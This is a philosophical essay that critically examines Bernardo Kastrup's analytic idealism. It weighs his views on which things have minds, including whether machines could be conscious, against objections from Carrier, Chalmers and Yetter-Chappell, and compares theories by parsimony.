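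But compressed information can still be accurate, as when a thermometer reduces the motion of countless air molecules to a single number. Compression explains why people miss most of what is there, but not why they would get the rest wrong. Kastrup also needs a real boundary between minds, and Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that a Markov blanket is originally a feature of a statistical model, so finding one in a model doesn't show that nature has a boundary in the same place.

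Neither argument implies that what lies behind perception is mental. Kastrup says that Friston's mathematics can be used "under any ontology", meaning whatever the world is ultimately made of, so it can't favour his own view. In Hoffman's own comparison, a silicon chip lies behind the blue rectangle. He does believe that reality consists of conscious agents, but he presents this as a separate hypothesis that people can reject while accepting the interface theory.

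## Which things have minds of their own

Kastrup needs the boundaries between minds to exist in nature, not only in a statistical model or in how people choose to describe things. The physical world can be divided up in countless ways, and something has to determine which pieces are subjects of experience. Rosenberg, whose argument against materialism Kastrup uses, called the difficulty of finding these boundaries the boundary problem.

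Panpsychists who take particles to be subjects still have to say which larger things are subjects. Kastrup (2015), in *The cognitive short-circuit of 'artificial consciousness'*, says that panpsychism implies that a thermostat, a ballpoint pen and a chair are conscious. This doesn't follow, because a crowd is made up of conscious people but need not have a mind of its own. A panpsychist can say the same of a chair, but then needs a rule for when particles combine into a subject.

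Many materialists say that whether a thing has a mind depends on its functional organisation, meaning how its states respond to its surroundings, affect one another and lead to action. On this view, a mind can be made of any material that allows this organisation, just as a titanium pump can serve as a heart. Kastrup holds that all living, metabolising organisms, and only they, have minds of their own.

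| | Panpsychists who start with particles | Materialists who look to function | Kastrup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Yes | No | No |
| Stone | Usually not as a whole | No | No |
| Amoeba | Only if its particles form one subject | Probably not, as its organisation is too simple | Yes |
| Computer | Only if its particles form one subject | Yes, with the right organisation | No |

Tying consciousness to life doesn't require idealism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth explores the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Glasgow's *Minimal Selfhood and the Origins of Consciousness* attributes an elementary form of consciousness to some simple animals and certain single-celled predators, such as amoebae.

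### The case for living organisms

Besides his argument from quantum physics, Kastrup appeals to Freya Mathews's point that the limits of inanimate objects are largely conventional. Someone who counts the spark plugs as part of a car because it won't run without them could also count the fuel, the air that burns it and the road that the tyres grip. There is no natural place to stop, just as there is no natural line between a mountain and the valley. The body seems different, because nobody can simply decide that a chair is part of them or that a patch of their skin isn't. A person perceives the light that reaches their retinas but not the light that hits the wall, and can move an arm, but not a chair, just by intending to.

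This is a good argument for a real boundary, but it doesn't put the boundary at the edge of the living body. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person can't feel or move their legs, although the legs are still alive and metabolizing. Kastrup could say the legs have experiences that the person can't report, as he does with the liver, but he would then no longer be relying on what the person can feel and do. A materialist would put the boundary inside the nervous system, because people don't feel a signal from the foot unless it reaches the brain.

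A robot also registers light only through its own camera and moves only its own arm. Kastrup would say that it neither perceives nor intends anything. He may be right, but then we can't use the limits of perception to find out which things have experiences, because we would need to know that first.

Kastrup next argues that sophisticated behaviour is a sign of inner life. *Difflugia* amoebae pick sand grains out of mud and build symmetrical, vase-shaped shells from them, and some botanists find plant behaviour so sophisticated that they have proposed a field called plant neurobiology. He adds that machines built to simulate living things "naturally don't count". Shamil Chandaria and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that a system optimised to talk like a person will do so whether or not it has the states that such talk normally expresses. This removes a reason to think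 that the machine has a mind, but doesn't give a reason to think that it lacks one. Similar reasoning applies to the amoeba, since natural selection would favour one that built good shells whether or not building them felt like anything.

Finally, Kastrup argues that life is a single natural category, distinguished from everything else by DNA, protein folding, mitosis and the other features of metabolism. Bacteria divide without mitosis, so the list isn't quite right, but an oak and an amoeba clearly have far more in common than either has with a car. His theory depends on how sharp the category's boundary is.

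### Viruses, frozen embryos and cells

A virus has genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and reproduces by taking over a cell's. The microbiologist Dorothy Crawford told Prospect that whether viruses are alive is "a moot point", though she leaned towards saying they aren't. Biologists who define life by genes and reproduction could count them as alive. Under Kastrup's criterion, a virus is clearly no more a subject than a stone is.

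Dormant organisms are harder for Kastrup to account for. Some bacterial spores survive for years with little or no detectable metabolism and then germinate. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, which almost stops their chemistry, and healthy children have been born from embryos frozen for about thirty years. If metabolism is how a separate mind looks from outside, an embryo's mind presumably ends when it is frozen, and a mind begins again when it is thawed. Kastrup could accept this, or say that some trace of metabolism continues. But if the mind does end, the embryo's preserved structure lets it begin again, and on his theory a structure in which nothing is happening is just another inanimate object.

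The cells of the body raise the most serious difficulty. A white blood cell crawls and engulfs bacteria much as an amoeba engulfs its food. In *Cell consciousness in BK's model*, a post on a forum about Kastrup's work, a reader called Justin (2020) argued that anyone who thinks bacteria are conscious has little reason to exclude white blood cells and neurons. He also found metabolism an arbitrary criterion and proposed instead a perceptual boundary between "me" and "not me", which individual cells have too. Another reader thought Kastrup would call the cells subdivisions of one organism in name only. That fits Kastrup's claim that cosmic consciousness divides at the level of beings with a unified experience.

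But biologists can take a cell out of a body and keep it alive. Cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 still divide in laboratories around the world. If a cell in a dish is a subject, as an amoeba is, it became one by leaving the body, even though it was already metabolising there. If it isn't, Kastrup has to explain why an amoeba with much the same machinery is. So metabolism alone doesn't settle whether a living thing has a mind of its own. Its organisation, in particular how it connects with its neighbours, seems to matter too.

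Slime moulds make the same change in the other direction. *Dictyostelium* amoebae live separately while food lasts. When they starve, tens of thousands of them gather into a slug that crawls towards light, and some of them die to form a stalk that holds up the others as spores. If both the amoebae and the slug are subjects, either many minds have become one, which Kastrup criticises panpsychists for relying on, or one mind contains many, which he would need to explain. If the slug isn't a subject, purposive behaviour is a less reliable sign of a mind than he supposes.

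Conjoined twins show that the number of metabolising bodies can differ from the number of minds. Many pairs share blood and organs, yet nobody doubts that they are two people. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses. Their family and doctors report that one can sense what touches the other and see something of what she sees. Most of the evidence comes from informal tests, but if the reports are accurate, the boundary between two minds can be partly open in healthy people. Kastrup can allow for this, since he accepts that one alter may have some access to another's experiences. But the arrangement of their brains makes the twins two people and seems to let them share sensations, as a materialist would expect.

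### Whether metabolism explains the boundary

Everything that people confidently regard as conscious metabolises. It also contains carbon and water, consists of cells and descends from the same distant ancestor, so the correlation can't show which of these features matters, if any does. The cases above suggest that a metabolising thing can lack a mind of its own, and that one body can have two minds.

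In Kastrup's theory, metabolism is what the boundary around a mind looks like from outside, not what produces it, just as a rash may be the visible sign of an infection. He wrote in 2015 that "for all practical purposes, dissociation is metabolism". Yet the alters of a patient with dissociative identity disorder, his only observed example of dissociation, share one metabolising body. At least in that case, new divisions between minds arise without any new metabolism. He could reply that only a division in cosmic consciousness looks like an organism, but he has no independent case to support this.

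The claim that everything is mental doesn't by itself determine which things have private minds, and other idealists have disagreed with Kastrup about this. *Conscious storms and the origin of life* (2021), an essay on the website of the Essentia Foundation, which Kastrup directs, combines idealism with the suggestion that the Earth's atmosphere may have a first-person perspective.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) try to supply the missing explanation in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. Their version, biological idealism, starts from the living self and works outwards, whereas Kastrup starts from a universal mind and divides it. They require autopoiesis, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes. A cell's enzymes, for example, help to make its membrane and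 more enzymes.

They argue that a subject needs a boundary to be distinct from everything else, and that any boundary will dissolve unless something maintains it, because disorder tends to increase. They conclude that only something that continually makes itself can remain a subject.

This is a better reason than correlation, but it has a gap. Zircon crystals have kept their boundaries for more than four billion years, far longer than any organism, without doing anything to maintain them. Bekkers and Ciaunica would rightly say that a crystal doesn't make its own boundary. But then lasting isn't what distinguishes a subject, and they need another reason to think that making one's own boundary gives one a point of view. Alters in a patient are also a difficulty for them, because no self-made physical boundary separates one alter from another.

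### Kastrup's case against conscious machines

Kastrup thinks nobody can create consciousness, because consciousness is all that exists. Building a conscious machine would mean causing a new dissociation. The only dissociations he knows of in nature look like living things, so he concludes, as he did in his 2017 paper, that the only reasonable way to try is to create life from nonliving matter. In *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'*, he frames the issue as a question about private inner life, which he says arose together with biology.

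Kastrup also gives reasons to doubt that computers have experiences that don't depend on idealism. A computer can simulate a kidney down to the molecules without producing urine, so he sees no reason to expect a simulated brain to have experiences. Brains are moist, use ATP as fuel and signal with chemicals, while computers are dry and move electric charges, so the two are alike only when described very abstractly.

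Kastrup (2023), in *AI won't be conscious and here is why*, adds that pipes, valves and water could in principle do everything a computer does. He estimates that the plumbing of a typical home does the work of about five to ten transistors, and asks how adding more pipes could make it conscious. He also argues that future computers will move charges through the same materials as today's, so anyone who expects them to be conscious should already worry about switching off a phone.

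The kidney example assumes what it is meant to show. Urine is a substance, and a simulation doesn't produce substances, but a simulated calculator does add. The dispute is over whether experience is more like urine or more like addition. Chandaria and colleagues make a similar criticism of John Searle's older argument that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. A reader commenting on Kastrup's essay noted that a dialysis machine does a kidney's work without any living cells.

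The plumbing example is a vivid version of the hard problem, which applies to brains too, since adding more neurons doesn't obviously explain experience either. Kastrup accepts this because he denies that brains produce consciousness. But if the problem applies to both, the example gives no reason to prefer cells to silicon.

A deeper problem with Kastrup's argument about materials is that he dismisses changes in how a computer is organised as "philosophically trivial" because they can't by themselves explain how consciousness could come from something unconscious. But an amoeba contains the same kinds of atoms as the mud around it and is alive because of how they are organised. If organisation can mark the difference between mud and a subject without explaining consciousness, he can't dismiss a machine's organisation for failing to explain it. He can still say that there is no evidence that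 any organisation other than metabolism marks a subject.

Kastrup admits that he can't refute the idea of conscious machines, but considers it about as plausible as a teapot in orbit around Saturn. Susan Schneider, who debated him on the subject, compared machines to aeroplanes, which fly without being birds. She defends a "wait and see" approach in *'Machine consciousness' is not lunacy*. Kastrup is right that her comparison establishes only a possibility, but his own argument from biology supports no more than the claim that living things are the only known cases of consciousness.

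Biologists may eventually create life in the laboratory. *Artificial life artificial consciousness*, an AXR Lab newsletter, reports that Dr. Adamala's team at the University of Minnesota has made a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and replicates in 12 hours. Professor Elani of Imperial College London calls it a "genuine milestone on the road" to life, but does not consider it alive. If researchers get from there to life in small steps, Kastrup will have to say which step creates a subject. A chemical system can be more or less alive, but it is hard to see how it could be partly true that someone is having an experience.

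### Testing machines if idealism is true

Bekkers and Ciaunica imagine a power supply that can run only one of two things, an AI that begs for its life or a premature baby's incubator. They conclude that unplugging the AI harms nobody. They reason that biological idealism is a better theory than materialism, that it requires a subject to be autopoietic (to make its own components), and that current AI systems aren't. A machine that did make its own components would meet this requirement, since they don't require a subject to be carbon-based.

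The conclusion depends most on the requirement of autopoiesis, and partly on how they use the word "consciousness". They use it for a basic kind of experience, undergoing the process of staying alive, which they distinguish from felt experience. On that definition, a machine that isn't alive can't be conscious. They say that if such a machine did have felt experience, it would be so unlike ours that it would need another name. But if the pleading AI could feel pain, unplugging it might harm it, whatever we called the pain.

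In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026), Chandaria, Seth and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, set aside the question of why there is any experience and ask which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They argue that an idealist can ask this too, because even if the world is mental, information can't change without a change in whatever carries it. Researchers could therefore examine a machine at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its resemblance to a self-maintaining organism, and its interaction with its surroundings.

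An idealist still doesn't have to accept a computational test as sufficient. Kastrup could use the same scheme and give all the weight to the organism level, where current AI systems do badly. In the group's illustrative calculations, the probability that a current language model is conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight each level gets and how one reads the evidence. Biological idealism is one choice of weights in this scheme, and the two papers differ mainly on whether that choice is justified.

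The approach assumes a lawful connection between a system's organisation and its experience, one that investigators can discover. Kastrup's theory includes such a connection, because it holds that a body is how an inner life looks from outside. It is less clear that anyone could discover the connection. He wrote in 2015 that there is "absolutely no way to definitively test" a machine for consciousness, because outsiders have access only to its architecture and behaviour. The same is true of the amoeba, yet he attributes a mind to it.

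## An orderly world that everyone shares

Most people who reject idealism do so because of ordinary experience. Stones are hard, furniture stays where people leave it, and nobody can stop the rain by wishing. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, Kastrup replies to objections based on such facts.

### Stones, candles and wishes

According to his biographer James Boswell, the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson kicked a large stone and said that he had refuted Berkeley. Kastrup answers that hardness and pain are qualities of experience, so feeling them can't show that anything exists outside experience. He is right about that, but he goes too far in suggesting that Johnson was unknowingly supporting idealism, since materialists also expect stones to feel hard. The stone would have stopped a numb foot too, and to explain this Kastrup needs something outside Johnson's mind. He holds that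 the stone is how thoughts in cosmic consciousness appear to Johnson, and those thoughts are outside Johnson's mind.

Kastrup uses these thoughts to explain how things persist unobserved. Where Berkeley relied on God to keep an unseen tree in existence, Kastrup relies on the experiences outside every alter, which continue while people sleep. If someone lights a candle, leaves for two hours and returns to find it five centimetres shorter, then for Kastrup a mental process went on in the empty room that would have looked like burning to anyone there. This account is consistent, but it doesn't quite keep the physical candle in existence. Kastrup writes that the physical world continues to exist in the form of these experiences, yet he also says that the physical world is how they appear to alters. In the second sense, only the source of the candle's appearance was in the room.

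Kastrup argues that nature can be mental even though people can't change it by imagining it different, because they can't control much of their own mental life either. Nobody chooses a nightmare, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can't stop their intrusive thoughts at will. But a nightmare often follows the dreamer's fears, whereas water boils at the same temperature whether the person watching is anxious or calm. Kastrup can explain the difference by saying that the nightmare takes place within the dreamer's own alter and the boiling takes place outside it.

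Another objection is that idealists turn the world into a dream, which people with separate bodies couldn't share. Kastrup replies that this assumes dreams happen inside bodies, whereas he thinks bodies exist inside consciousness. He explains the shared world by saying that the same thoughts surround every alter, much as a materialist says that one cup causes two people's experiences of it. But the thoughts must then be as detailed as the cup, because if one person sees the handle on the left, the person opposite has to see it on the right.

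Stars also shone for billions of years before anything was alive. Kastrup says that this counts against idealism only if consciousness began with biology, which he denies. In his theory, the experiences behind the stars came first, and life began when parts of cosmic consciousness split off. Carrier ridicules the idea that people caused all the evidence of cosmic history when they first opened their eyes, but Kastrup isn't committed to that. However, he thinks that perceivers supply time, so it is unclear how anything could have happened before there were perceivers. Something in cosmic consciousness that isn't itself time would have to appear to people as a history of billions of years, and Kastrup doesn't explain this in the paper.

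Some critics also confuse idealism with solipsism. Kastrup points out that in his theory other people have inner lives and a world exists outside each person's mind. Unlike a solipsist, who can say he dreamed up the laws of nature and everyone's agreement about them, an idealist has to explain both. Idealism is therefore not solipsism, but if Kastrup is right that there was only ever one subject, other people's lives are real and that same subject is living all of them.

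### Why a mind would obey the laws of physics

Hydrogen in a galaxy billions of light years away absorbs the same pattern of colours as hydrogen in a laboratory, once astronomers correct for the expansion of the universe. Human thoughts are much less regular, which makes it odd to suppose that thoughts underlie hydrogen.

Kastrup replies that we shouldn't expect cosmic consciousness to resemble a human mind. Natural selection made human thoughts changeable, and cosmic consciousness never went through it. He compares the laws of nature to archetypes, the psychologist Carl Jung's term for inborn templates that shape mental life. These templates would limit how cosmic consciousness can behave, just as the shape of a drumskin limits how it can vibrate. Materialists also have to take the basic laws as given, and Kastrup says he accepts the same laws but places them in cosmic consciousness.

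Carrier objects that this explains how a mental world *could* be orderly, but not why anyone should expect it to be. Carrier argues that a world made by or out of mind could have behaved like a cartoon or a fantasy novel, whereas materialists expect impersonal laws and simple basic parts. Kastrup can predict the same order only by adding that his cosmic mind happens to behave exactly as matter would.

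Carrier overstates what materialism predicts. He admits that it doesn't imply quarks in particular, but the bare claim that everything is physical doesn't imply stable atoms or laws regular enough for anyone to discover, either. The claim seems to imply them partly because people learned what "physical" means in a world that was already orderly.

His objection is still serious because Kastrup elsewhere treats human minds as the best available sample of mind, citing their dissociation to support his account of private minds. Yet he does not infer from the disorder of human minds that minds in general are disorderly, because he attributes that disorder to evolution. The capacity to dissociate may also have evolved, perhaps as a way of coping with trauma. Kastrup needs a reason to generalise from dissociation but not from disorder.

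An idealist could try to answer Carrier by deriving the laws from what experiences are like. Chalmers discusses a proposal by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch that experiences have causal powers by their nature. Pain, for example, disposes whoever feels it to avoid certain situations. If every law worked like this, the experiences in a mental world would make it lawful without separate templates. Chalmers finds the idea particularly attractive within a single cosmic mind, where one experience would lead to another in the same subject. But nobody has identified an experience whose nature would make gravity fall to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles.

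The more closely a cosmic mind follows physics, the less it resembles a mind. Chalmers calls this the austerity problem. If its experiences have only the structure of physics, it does very little thinking, valuing or reasoning. If it has other experiences as well, they seem to make no difference to the world that people observe. Chalmers suggests that an intelligent cosmic subject might simulate universes in its imagination, perhaps to learn how they turn out. Its interest in the result would explain why it follows the rules. Kastrup can't easily adopt this solution, because his cosmic consciousness doesn't reflect on its own thoughts and has no plan.

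### Why mental activity would look like matter

Kastrup asks the reader to consider a brain exposed during surgery. The surgeons can see, touch and cut it, and nothing about its appearance suggests love affairs or disappointments, yet the patient has had them. So an inner life can look like a lump of tissue. Since the brain is made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, Kastrup thinks it is not at all implausible that the inanimate universe also has an inner life behind it.

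The example shows that people can't rule out an inner life just by looking, but it is much weaker as a reason to believe in a universal one. Although the brain's atoms are still there an hour after death, nearly everyone in the debate, including Kastrup, thinks the inner life they corresponded to no longer continues in the same way. Kastrup would say the dead brain is now the appearance of thoughts outside any alter, but that assumes the claim the living brain was supposed to support.

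He also mentions a 2012 study that found structural similarities between brains and the universe at its largest scales. Carrier, responding to Kastrup's use of the same finding elsewhere, says that similar physical constraints can produce similar networks. Trees and coastlines have similar branching or jagged patterns, but that doesn't mean they share other traits.

The amount of detail in the appearance is harder to explain. Carrier asks why a cosmic mind would need quarks, since people could have had all their ordinary experiences without them. Kastrup thinks perception is a code that evolution shaped. Evolution might explain why people notice ripe fruit, but it didn't equip them to count molecules. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules are in a given amount of a substance, including methods based on the jiggling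 of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, and radioactivity. They gave roughly the same answer, which for 18 grams of water, about a mouthful, is 6 followed by 23 zeros.

The agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if the number came only from how people's senses encode the world. Kastrup could say that the encoding preserves something about its source, and he accepts that perceptions correspond to their causes. But then the thoughts behind a mouthful of water must have a structure that yields this number by a dozen different methods. They would look like matter because they are organised like matter, which raises the suspicion that they *are* matter.

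### Whether idealism only renames the physical world

If something outside every personal mind obeys the laws of physics and existed before life, calling it experience may seem to change only its name. Kastrup calls this the equivalence objection.

One of Kastrup's replies repeats his argument from simplicity. He compares idealists to people who suppose that the Earth continues beyond the horizon, and materialists to people who infer a second, "shadow" Earth instead. But this comparison assumes that the two inferences differ, so it can't show that they do.

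He also says that the theories have different consequences. For a materialist, consciousness ends when the body dies, whereas for Kastrup only the dissociation ends. This difference is real but smaller than it may sound. Cosmic consciousness continues, as it did before the person was born, but that doesn't by itself imply that anyone will remember the person's life.

A better reply starts from the point that physics describes structure. In *Idealism Without God*, the philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell gives the example of energy, which textbooks define roughly as a system's ability to do work. The definition doesn't specify what the system is made of, so an idealist can use it unchanged. Two people can therefore accept every equation in physics and still disagree about whether anything was felt in the billions of years before life. One of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is about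 more than words.

The objection does count against using the word "thoughts". If the universe has only raw experience, as Kastrup proposed in 2017, its activity is mental only in the sense that it feels like something. That is enough for idealism as Chalmers defines it, but many people who hear that the universe consists of thoughts will imagine more than that.

### The order among possible experiences

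Phenomenalists are macro-idealists who build physical things out of actual and possible experiences. They escape the charge of renaming because they posit nothing outside people's minds. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, for example, described matter as permanent possibilities of sensation. Chalmers objects that this leaves the order of the experiences unexplained, and counting the possible experiences shows the force of his objection.

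Suppose a cup stands on a table for an hour, and someone could look at it from any of 100 places in any of the 60 minutes. That makes 6,000 truths about what a person would see. On the usual view, they all follow from the shape and position of one cup, together with the way light travels. A phenomenalist can't use the cup to explain them, so it seems an enormous coincidence that the handle would appear where it should from all 100 places.

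The philosopher Michael Pelczar replies that most truths about possible experiences follow from a smaller set that expresses the laws of nature and the conditions the world started from. Chalmers answers that the smaller set is still vast, because it has to cover every way people might confirm the laws. Pelczar accepts that this complexity is a disadvantage, but thinks theories with a separate world behind the experiences have worse problems.

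Kastrup avoids the objection by explaining the possible experiences of the cup through the thoughts behind it, which exist whether or not anyone looks and would cause all 6,000 views. Chalmers therefore considers cosmic idealism better placed than phenomenalism. He adds that an idealist can still be asked what keeps the cosmic experiences in order, and this question brings back Carrier's objection.

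The part of Kastrup's theory that resembles Berkeley's also faces an objection. Chalmers notes that once someone posits hidden facts that cause all the appearances of physical things, "there is some pressure" to say that these facts *are* the physical facts. If the thoughts behind the cup have its structure and produce every view of it, it is natural to call them the cup. The cup would then exist unobserved and have a mental inner nature. Kastrup rejects this conclusion by appealing to quantum experiments, but because those experiments leave several interpretations open, he could accept it and still be an idealist.

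### A world made of every point of view

Yetter-Chappell's own theory stays closer to the way things look. She sets it out at length in *The view from everywhere* (2025), where she aims to make philosophers take idealism seriously. According to a 2021 blog post, *Helen interviewed on Idealism*, she was only about 30 per cent confident in it.

Yetter-Chappell asks which features of Berkeley's God keep an unseen tree in existence. God's love and intentions seem unnecessary. On the simplest reading of Berkeley, all that matters is that God experiences the tree's greenness, its shape and the roughness of its bark, and that these experiences belong together. She therefore keeps the experiences but not God. In her view, the physical world is one vast unity of experiences, which she compares to a tapestry. The relations that unify a person's experience of seeing a tree while hearing the wind also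 unify this world. Because its experiences actually exist, she doesn't have to build the tree out of merely possible experiences.

The tapestry includes how each thing appears from every point of view and to every kind of perceiver. A daffodil looks yellow to most people, might look purple to someone with inverted colour vision, and shows ultraviolet stripes to a bee. In *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, Yetter-Chappell ties each colour to a perspective to avoid the contradiction of a flower that is both yellow and purple all over. When someone sees the flower, the yellow that appears from their perspective becomes part of their mind while remaining part of the tapestry. In a hallucination, the yellow is part of only the perceiver's mind.

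Yetter-Chappell's view explains more simply than Kastrup's why mental activity looks like matter. Kastrup thinks the daffodil's colour is a code for thoughts that don't resemble it. On Yetter-Chappell's view, the colour people see is part of the daffodil, so no hidden mental activity has to appear as something else.

But her theory makes the order among the appearances harder to explain. When lightning strikes a tree, the human's and the bee's views of it have to change together. A materialist would say that both creatures see the same burning tree, but on her theory the burning tree consists of these views. Yetter-Chappell raises the problem and says that the match can't be "just a brute miracle". She compares the views to threads woven into a tapestry, where lifting one thread lifts the others. Likewise, if someone sees a blue circle and a line cuts through the blue, it cuts through the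 circle too.

The blue circle is a favourable example, because the colour fills the shape, and dividing one divides the other. A bee's ultraviolet stripes don't fill human yellow in this way. Someone who knew how the yellow changed could not work out how the stripes changed without a further rule connecting them. Yetter-Chappell considers adding higher-level laws to coordinate the ordinary ones, which would secure the match but increase the number of laws. In her later paper she also says that microscopic parts of the tapestry give rise to the larger ones by law. That provides something like a common source, but each kind of appearance would still need its own law linking it to the molecules.

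Nevin Climenhaga's *Tyron Goldschmidt and Kenneth L. Pearce (eds.): Idealism* (2024) is a sympathetic review of the collection that contains her first paper. Climenhaga objects that no embodied creature could perceive the inside of a black hole. If the tapestry contains only experiences that some creature could have, the inside is missing, unless there can be experiences without a body, such as God's. The first second after the Big Bang is a better example, because nothing could have survived then, whereas general relativity allows someone who falls into a very large black hole to look around for a while before dying.

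Yetter-Chappell can reply that the tapestry doesn't need perceivers, only experiences *as if* from every perspective. In that case, the early universe consisted of experiences like those of creatures that didn't yet exist, including ultraviolet as bees see it. Kastrup's account of cosmic history is less strange, because he thinks there were no perceptions before life, but he says much less about what did exist then.

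A theist might also ask who has all these experiences. Yetter-Chappell is inclined to say that the tapestry has an experiencer, but that this is nothing over and above the experiences. Her cosmic mind may therefore be closer to Kastrup's than its lack of a person suggests, since his has no beliefs about itself either. The two philosophers differ more over human minds. Yetter-Chappell thinks it most natural to treat these as additional to the tapestry, connected to it by laws like those a dualist posits between brain and experience. Unlike Kastrup, she doesn't have to explain how one universal subject split into many, but she does have to accept those laws as basic.

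## How much each theory assumes and explains

In the 2018 paper that sets out his theory, Kastrup claims that idealism accounts for the facts with fewer assumptions than materialism, panpsychism or cosmopsychism, and explains more than they do. He relies on Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more than one needs. He doesn't claim that idealism is the only theory that fits an orderly, shared world.

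### One Earth or two

Kastrup accepts that everyone except a solipsist has to infer something beyond their own experience, because people share a world that none of them controls. He compares this inference to looking toward the horizon. The visible Earth stands for a person's own experience, and the land beyond the horizon stands for experience outside them. A "shadow" Earth, with the same layout but a different nature, stands for matter.

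The image of two Earths fits dualism better than materialism, because dualists take both experience and matter as basic. Materialists take only matter as basic. They think experience, the visible Earth in the image, is a small part of the material world, since a taste, for example, is something that happens in a brain. Materialists, like idealists, therefore assume only one basic kind of thing.

Kastrup would answer that tastes can't be brain processes, so materialists have two kinds of thing. But this repeats the conceptual argument against materialism. If that argument succeeds, materialism is false and its simplicity doesn't matter, and if it fails, materialists have as few kinds as Kastrup. Counting kinds therefore helps him against dualists but adds nothing to his case against materialists.

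It also isn't obvious that a theory gains anything by merging two kinds of thing into one. *Properties are potatoes* argues that identifying one kind of thing with another, such as material objects with regions of spacetime, never counts in a theory's favour, except perhaps when it leads towards a single category of thing. Both Kastrup and a materialist could claim this exception.

Kastrup's idealism has the advantage of starting from something familiar. Everyone has experienced consciousness, and he argues that nobody has encountered matter outside it. He compares materialism with pancomputationalism, the view that the universe consists of pure computation with nothing doing the computing. Anyone who finds pancomputationalism absurd compared with materialism, he says, should doubt materialism compared with idealism for the same reason. Materialism and pancomputationalism each replace something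 closer to experience with something more abstract.

But nobody has observed the universal mind either, and if we infer it from the minds we know, it should resemble them. No mind anyone has encountered is like Kastrup's cosmic consciousness, which had no perceptions before there were alters, doesn't know that it is thinking, and follows the laws of physics exactly.

### Ways of counting

Psychologists have used Occam's razor both to criticise and to defend the idea that chimpanzees can attribute mental states to others, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Such disputes last partly because people count different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing a theory posits, from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of its basic principles.

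The number of individual things can matter too. Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing one new planet, Neptune. A theory that proposed 83 new planets would have been much worse, even though it added no further kinds of thing.

Suppose five people watch a candle burn. A materialist counts one candle and five experiences of it. Kastrup also counts six things, one process in cosmic consciousness and five perceptions of it. A phenomenalist counts only the five experiences, but must separately assume all the truths about possible experiences that the others can derive from one candle or one process.

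In a commentary printed with Kastrup's paper on mind and matter, Itay Shani argues that a theory's simplicity depends partly on how efficiently everything else follows from what the theory treats as basic. In logic, for example, a system with fewer rules can need more complicated proofs. Kastrup had written that nobody should posit anything more abstract than experience unless the observations can't be explained without it. He accepted Shani's point "unreservedly" and limited his rule to cases where avoiding the abstraction doesn't make the explanation too convoluted.

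Some philosophers count only fundamental things when judging how much a theory assumes, a principle known as the Laser. This favors Kastrup's idealism, which has exactly one fundamental thing. But a materialist can also treat the entire universe as the one fundamental thing, as Jonathan Schaffer's argument from quantum entanglement allows. Simon Thunder examines the arguments for replacing Occam's razor with the Laser and concludes that none of them is good enough.

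### What each theory adds

Kastrup can't explain the world from consciousness alone. He also assumes that cosmic consciousness is inherently disposed to become active, since otherwise there would be no experiences, and that the laws of nature are irreducible patterns within it. He adds dissociation to explain private minds and impingement to explain how those minds perceive anything.

The disposition and the laws don't put Kastrup at a disadvantage, since materialists can take the same laws, and fields with a similar disposition, as basic. Dissociation and impingement do, because materialists don't need them. They can say that two people don't taste each other's coffee because they have separate brains, and that people perceive the cup because light from it reaches their eyes. Kastrup has to assume a capacity to divide, a rule that puts the divisions at living organisms, and a form of influence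 that crosses a boundary without joining the minds on either side.

Materialists need to explain why any physical process is an experience, and Kastrup thinks they can't. Many of them only state which process is which experience. If people can have a thousand kinds of experience, that takes a thousand statements of the form "this taste is that pattern of neural firing".

Kastrup also needs a thousand statements of the form "this taste looks like that pattern of firing". He holds that every experience has its own appearance in the brain, and nothing about bitterness implies what it will look like to a neuroscientist. He could shorten the list by finding a general rule that connects experiences with their appearances, but so could a materialist.

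| | What is basic | Laws or principles added | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Matter, or the fields that physicists describe | Laws of physics; a match between brain processes and experiences | The shared world; separate minds, if brains produce them | Why any physical process comes with experience |
| Panpsychism | Matter whose smallest parts have simple experiences | Laws of physics; a rule for when small subjects combine | The shared world; how experience can have physical effects | How small subjects could make up a person |
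| Analytic idealism | One universal consciousness | A disposition to activity; laws of physics; dissociation; impingement; a match between experiences and their appearances | The shared world; separate minds, if dissociation can divide a subject | How one subject could have many private points of view; why its activity looks like matter |

Kastrup can reasonably claim to assume less than panpsychists, who also take experience as basic. He posits one basic subject instead of countless tiny ones, though he needs a principle to explain how it divides, just as they need one to explain how theirs combine. Some panpsychists also give particles nonmental properties, and some cosmopsychists give the universe such properties, so they have two kinds of basic property where he has one. Kastrup chose idealism over this kind of cosmopsychism because it is more economical, provided that it can account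 for the relevant facts.

Analytic idealism's added assumptions seem a greater disadvantage when it is compared with materialism. Carrier (2026), in comments on his own essay about Kastrup, compares them to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to keep the Earth at the centre of their models. He quotes Kastrup's admission that materialism and panpsychism are "prima facie more easily reconcilable" with facts such as the shared world and the dependence of experience on the brain. One of Carrier's readers fairly objected that "prima facie" means only at first sight, since Kastrup goes on to argue for the opposite conclusion. Carrier also says that materialists need no epicycles to explain the facts of consciousness, but that would be true only if the match between brain processes and experiences needed no explanation.

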